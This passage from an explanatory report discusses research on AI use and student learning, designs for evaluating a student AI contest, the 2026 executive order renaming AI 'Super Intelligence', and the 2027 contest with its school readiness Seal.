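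The loss of 1.4 standard deviations is also suspiciously large. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across many subjects narrows the spread of scores, and that the figure would be about half as large within a single subject. Even half that loss is more than twice the gain in Sierra Leone.

The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with about 1,000 Turkish high school students, which Strömberg and colleagues and Oreopoulos and Low both describe. Students with an unrestricted chatbot solved more practice problems but did worse on a later exam taken without it. A version limited to tutoring avoided this harm. Because the researchers assigned the versions, students' loss of interest in school can't explain the result.

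The other Chinese study is a national survey of more than 320,000 pupils. *China's AI education push* (Stan, 2026), citing the Reuters investigation, reports that those who used AI at least three times a week scored lower than lighter users on memory, comprehension, analysis and creativity. The pupils valued AI's help with their studies but worried about becoming dependent on it, according to Phoenix's *Nearly 200 Million Chinese Students Enter AI Classrooms* (2026). The survey is weaker evidence than the county study, despite its much larger sample, because it compares different pupils at one moment. Heavy use might weaken comprehension, or pupils who don't understand the lesson might ask a chatbot more often.

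The OECD's latest PISA results, from more than 760,000 students in 91 countries, also show lower scores among those who use AI, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). Here too, it is unclear whether the AI use or the lower scores came first.

Phoenix described a sensible rule set by a Beijing parent. Her daughter must think about a mathematics problem alone for 15 minutes before asking AI, then solve it again without help a few days later. A contest team that had a chatbot write its code might learn as little as the students who outsourced their homework. A supervising adult could adapt the rule to check for this by asking each member to explain part of the code a week later.

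### How to measure the contest's effect

Researchers could use data the organizers already have to study the effect of winning. In most states, only one team in each category and track becomes state champion. When the runner-up is only a point or two behind, the order may depend mainly on which judges the two teams happened to get. A *regression discontinuity* study could compare these narrow winners and losers a year later, and any consistent difference would probably be due to winning.

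Comparing state winners with runners-up would measure the effect of winning a state title and of preparing for the regional contest. It couldn't show what students learn from doing a project, because both groups did one.

A lottery could test whether mentoring helps. If 200 teams wanted mentors from the National Science Foundation's program and it had places for only 100, drawing lots would be the fairest way to choose and would also create a control group. With three students per team, and allowing for teammates' tendency to score alike, a study of that size would have a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.27 standard deviations, close to the gain in Sierra Leone. It could easily miss a smaller effect, so researchers would need to combine several rounds or recruit more teams.

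To measure the effect of entering at all, the organizers would have to change who enters. They can't force classes to enter, but they could choose 200 fifth-grade classes and send a random half of them a personal invitation with help in registering. Suppose 40 of the 100 invited classes enter and only 10 of the others do. At the end of the year, every class takes the same test, whether or not it entered, and the invited classes average 1.5 points higher than the others. The invitation raised entry by 30 percentage points, so the gain for a class that entered because of it is 1.5 ÷ 0.3, or five points.

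The calculation assumes that an invitation has no effect on a class that doesn't enter. That's reasonable if the invitation is a letter and a form, but less so if it's a visit from an enthusiastic engineer. Researchers also have to include the invited classes that didn't enter, because leaving them out would again compare keen classes with ordinary ones.

The faulty insect classifier would be an adequate test of competence. Recording what students do would measure interest better than asking how they feel the week after a trip to the White House. Schools know who signs up for a computing course the following year, and the organizers know who enters the contest again.

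## The second round under a new name, September to December 2026

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after Melania Trump's visit to North Carolina, the president changed the government's name for AI by signing Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The first lady launched the contest's second round in October as the Presidential SI Challenge.

### What the order changed

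Trump directed every executive department and agency to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that the instruction covers official letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. It excludes statutes because a president can't amend them, and it doesn't bind Congress, states, companies or schools.

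The order justifies the change by saying that American scientists named the field of artificial intelligence 70 years ago and that the technology has since gone far beyond what they envisioned. It argues that today's leading systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", so a grander name describes them better. This reasoning is fair for the strongest models of 2026, which do work that would have astonished the field's founders, but it is much weaker for everything else that Trump renamed.

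The order defines super intelligence using the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Trump used the same definition in a January 2025 order on AI (Federal Register, 2025). It covers almost any software that makes predictions or decisions, regardless of how well it does so, including spam filters and programs that plan school bus routes.

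Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) noted that the adviser, Michael Kratsios, also chairs the task force behind the contest. His draft was due by 28 November, though only Congress could make it law. If he kept the old scope, the new definition would add nothing, but if he required a minimum level of ability, many of the systems that agencies had just renamed would no longer qualify. In early December, Giella was still giving the borrowed definition.

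### Super intelligence and superintelligence

*Superintelligence*, usually written as one word, was already the normal term for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. AI companies define it in slightly different ways. Guy Zidkia, who runs a company called mylo AI, gave Giella a typical definition, saying it is intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field".

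People mostly use the word "superintelligence" when they discuss how powerful AI might become and whether anyone could control it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon. He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a system 1,000 times smarter than people in every field.

The order's definition of super intelligence (SI) would include a superintelligence of Wang's kind, but almost all the systems it covers are less capable than that. It covers the classifier that Carrie Robledo's second graders trained, even if that classifier labels an ant a beetle because the ant is sitting on a leaf.

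This could easily cause trouble in schools. A teacher might send home a consent form saying the class will "build a super intelligence tool" in the same week that a parent reads that Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, as he did in early December. The parent might conclude that Sanders wants to ban the insect lesson, or that the school is letting seven-year-olds build something dangerous. The teacher can clear this up in a minute, but only if they know that the word has two meanings.

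A high school student who looks up "superintelligence" for a contest project will find mostly material about machines taking control from humans, and very little that helps with a tool for planning bus routes. The student may also have trouble with older material, because almost every textbook, course and research paper on the subject uses the term "AI".

The change removes a useful distinction from public debate. If an official announces that the government has "tested the safety of SI", listeners can't tell whether it tested a chatbot that answers tax questions or a system that might escape human control. The two need very different tests, and a good result for the chatbot wouldn't show that the other system is safe.

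The new name also fits badly with one of the contest's aims. The federal contest page, *Presidential AI Challenge*, promised that early training would "demystify this technology", and Kratsios said at the June ceremony that AI needed demystifying. The name "artificial intelligence" was never very clear, but it at least shows a child that people made the technology, while "super intelligence" mainly makes it sound impressive.

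### Supporters and critics of the name

Trump defended the change again on 4 December. "It's not artificial, it's super," he said, calling the new term much more accurate. He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful with it. He had earlier called anyone who still used the old term "the enemy".

Zidkia argued more calmly that the name reflects where existing technology is going, from specialized programs toward more versatile systems, and doesn't create a new technology. That is a sensible reason to talk about superintelligence more often, but less so to apply the word to software that is neither versatile nor new.

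Other accounts put more weight on politics. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the signing followed a White House summit where technology executives signed a separate accord. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that the president wanted a more flattering name for an industry under pressure. But the name is a strange choice if he wanted to calm people down, since many Americans will have heard it in warnings like Wang's.

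California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded the next day by ordering state agencies to keep using the term artificial intelligence "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal ...". A California teacher could receive federal materials that say SI and state materials that say AI for the same software.

On 1 December Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would not adopt the term either. He made an exception for the most advanced language models, if they have met or nearly met "the high bar of super intelligence". Lieu's objection is the most useful of these because he wants to reserve the word for the systems it was meant to describe.

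Federal officials have mostly complied with the order, but not consistently. Giella found a State Department page that presents a supply chain initiative as the department's main effort on "Super Intelligence" but uses "AI" four times further down. The Energy Department, which does much of the contest's practical work, announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. The contest's federal page still had the old name on 2 October, three days after the order.

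### The 2027 contest

The second round is officially called the 2027 Presidential SI Challenge, after the year it will end. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump's Push To Replace 'Artificial Intelligence' Reaches Melania's 2027 Student Competition* (2026) linked the name directly to the September order.

The basic idea is the same. Students in kindergarten through grade 12 work in teams to explore, develop or apply the technology to a problem in their community, and educators can also take part. The winners will again go to the White House for an award. According to Alwihda Info's *États-Unis : Melania Trump lance le Défi présidentiel de la super-intelligence 2027* (2026), the first lady said in her launch statement that America's future security, prosperity and global leadership depended on the next generation. She had linked children to national leadership in much the same way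 in June and September.

The main addition to the second contest is a role for whole schools. The first contest aimed to encourage "AI interest and competency" among young people. Giella said in November that the second also encourages schools to develop "SI interest, readiness and competency" in their students. The White House has created an award for readiness.

News coverage of the launch focused on the name and the award and included little about scoring. The organizers changed the first-round rules several times, once only six weeks before the deadline, so teams would be safer using the current rules on the ORISE website than the old guidebook. They would especially benefit from checking whether judges still give ten points for relevance to the president's priorities and whether any points now depend on privacy or bias.

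### The First Lady Seal of SI Readiness

Schools can earn the First Lady Seal of SI Readiness by completing milestones. They must sign up by 18 December 2026 and finish by 30 April 2027. According to Alwihda Info, the Seal is for schools that show rigorous progress in preparing students and teachers to use the technology responsibly and competently.

This could correct the contest's biggest weakness as a way of teaching AI literacy, which is that it reaches only volunteers. A school that has to prepare all its students would have to include those who aren't interested. Schools also needn't compete with each other for the Seal, so thousands could earn it in the same year if the milestones are open to everyone.

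It isn't entirely clear whether every participating school can earn the Seal. Giella described it as something participating schools and students could earn by completing the milestones. But Giella also paraphrased the first lady as saying, in a television interview on 20 November, that schools "chosen to compete" could earn it, which suggests some kind of selection. The difference matters to a school that wants better AI lessons but has no team to enter.

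The Seal's value depends mostly on what the milestones measure and who checks them, and neither account of the launch explains this. A good test of a milestone is whether a school could complete it without any student learning anything. The milestones below are invented examples that show how much the answer can vary.

| Possible milestone | What it would show | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The school enters a team in the contest | A few people were interested | Registration records |
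| The school adopts a policy on AI | Rules exist on paper | Read the policy |
| Every teacher completes two hours of training | Teachers attended | Certificates |
| Every student has three lessons on how AI works and fails | The school taught the subject | Lesson plans and samples of students' work |
| Most students can explain why a faulty image classifier fails | Students understood something | An outside scorer marks a random sample |

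A school could complete the first three with almost no effect on its students. The last would be the best evidence of AI literacy, but it would also take the most effort, and organizers who want many schools to succeed have a reason to prefer the easier ones.

Checking is difficult at this scale. Suppose 1,000 schools report that they have finished, and the organizers can afford to visit 50 of them, chosen at random. A school that had made up its results would have only a 5 percent chance of a visit, which wouldn't deter many principals. But the visits would still show the organizers roughly how far to trust the Seal, which they can't learn from the schools' reports alone. If a tenth of the schools had exaggerated, 50 visits would almost certainly find at least one of them, and most likely about five.

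A school that signs up on the last day has 19 weeks to finish, including the winter holidays and usually a spring break. That's enough for a policy, some teacher training and a short series of lessons. One class hour every two weeks would even meet Beijing's minimum of eight for a full year. But 19 weeks probably isn't enough for the schools that need help most, those with no teacher who knows the subject.

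The schools that finish may therefore be the ones that were nearly ready before they heard of the Seal. Researchers face the same problem with contests, because the students who enter are already keen. A school that has taught computer science for ten years might need only to collect its paperwork, while one that starts from nothing could make far more progress and still miss the April date. If the Seal is supposed to reward progress, the organizers need to know where each school began. They could find out with a short test in January and another in April.

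Coverage up to early December included no figures for how many schools or teams had signed up, but there were two weeks left to do so. The launch publicity relied on the first round's total of more than 20,000 students. About 1 percent of the country's schools would be 1,300 schools. The number that finish in April will be more informative than the number that sign up in December, particularly since the first-round total may include many students who never submitted a project.

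### More NSF money for mentors

The National Science Foundation is again offering extra money to researchers who support the contest. It published its funding letter on 27 October and aims to give students hands-on experience and earlier access to good lessons on AI.

NSF has changed who is eligible. In the first round, it invited researchers with active grants from its education directorate. This time those researchers must have projects related to SI, but NSF has also invited grantees from ExLENT, a program for hands-on learning in new technologies run jointly by its education and technology directorates. The new group should know more about AI on average. But the SI requirement could exclude a researcher who has spent years working with rural schools on another subject, such as biology, and who might have been good at finding students nobody else would reach.

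Timing was a weakness of the first round, when one Texas team of mentors received its money only seven weeks before projects were due. The same could happen in the second round. If its deadline also falls around 20 January, a researcher who read the letter on the day it appeared would have 12 weeks to apply, get the money, find a team and help it build something. But some first-round grants run into 2027, so those mentors could start earlier.

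Monya Ruffin, the acting head of the education directorate, said the contest could interest students in SI and strengthen "educators' comfort level and adoption of SI in classroom settings". Comfort and adoption are easier to achieve than understanding, because a teacher can be comfortable with a chatbot and use it every day without noticing its mistakes. NSF's example was better than Ruffin's description. It was again Robledo, who received NSF support in the first round and whose lesson had children look for the mistakes. Her project is still called "AI Insect Detectives" in the announcement, which otherwise uses "SI".

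### The November interview

On 20 November the first lady promoted the contest and the Seal on Fox Business. She said she does some of her own research with AI, but warned people "to be vigilant and not believe everything" they get from AI agents and language models.

This warning was more specific than most of her earlier ones. In January she had told students not to surrender their thinking to AI, which is good advice about effort. In November she was talking about accuracy, and students can act on that right away by checking a date or quotation from a chatbot. A good milestone for the Seal would be to give students ten chatbot answers, three of them wrong, and count how many errors they find.

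Tracy Weeks, who directs education policy at Instructure, supported the first lady's program in the same Newsweek article. Instructure makes Canvas, software that many schools use to organize courses and assignments, so Weeks has a commercial interest in schools feeling at ease with technology. She saw the program's core as encouraging students and educators to "get more familiar with AI, be more comfortable with it", because students would need it at work. (She said "AI", like nearly everyone outside the federal government.)

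Weeks also described an "education paradox" in which school districts know they have to prepare children for a future with AI but also want to limit screen time, choose age-appropriate tools and keep children safe. These aims conflict much less in a short lesson on why a classifier makes mistakes than when every child uses AI on a laptop for mathematics, reading and homework.

The first lady's warning may be harder to follow now that the government calls the technology "super intelligence", because a nine-year-old might well be less willing to doubt an answer from a "super intelligence" than one from a "computer program". This is a guess, but a school could test it cheaply by giving 200 fifth graders the same ten answers, telling a random half that they came from "AI" and the rest that they came from "super intelligence", and comparing how many errors each group catches.
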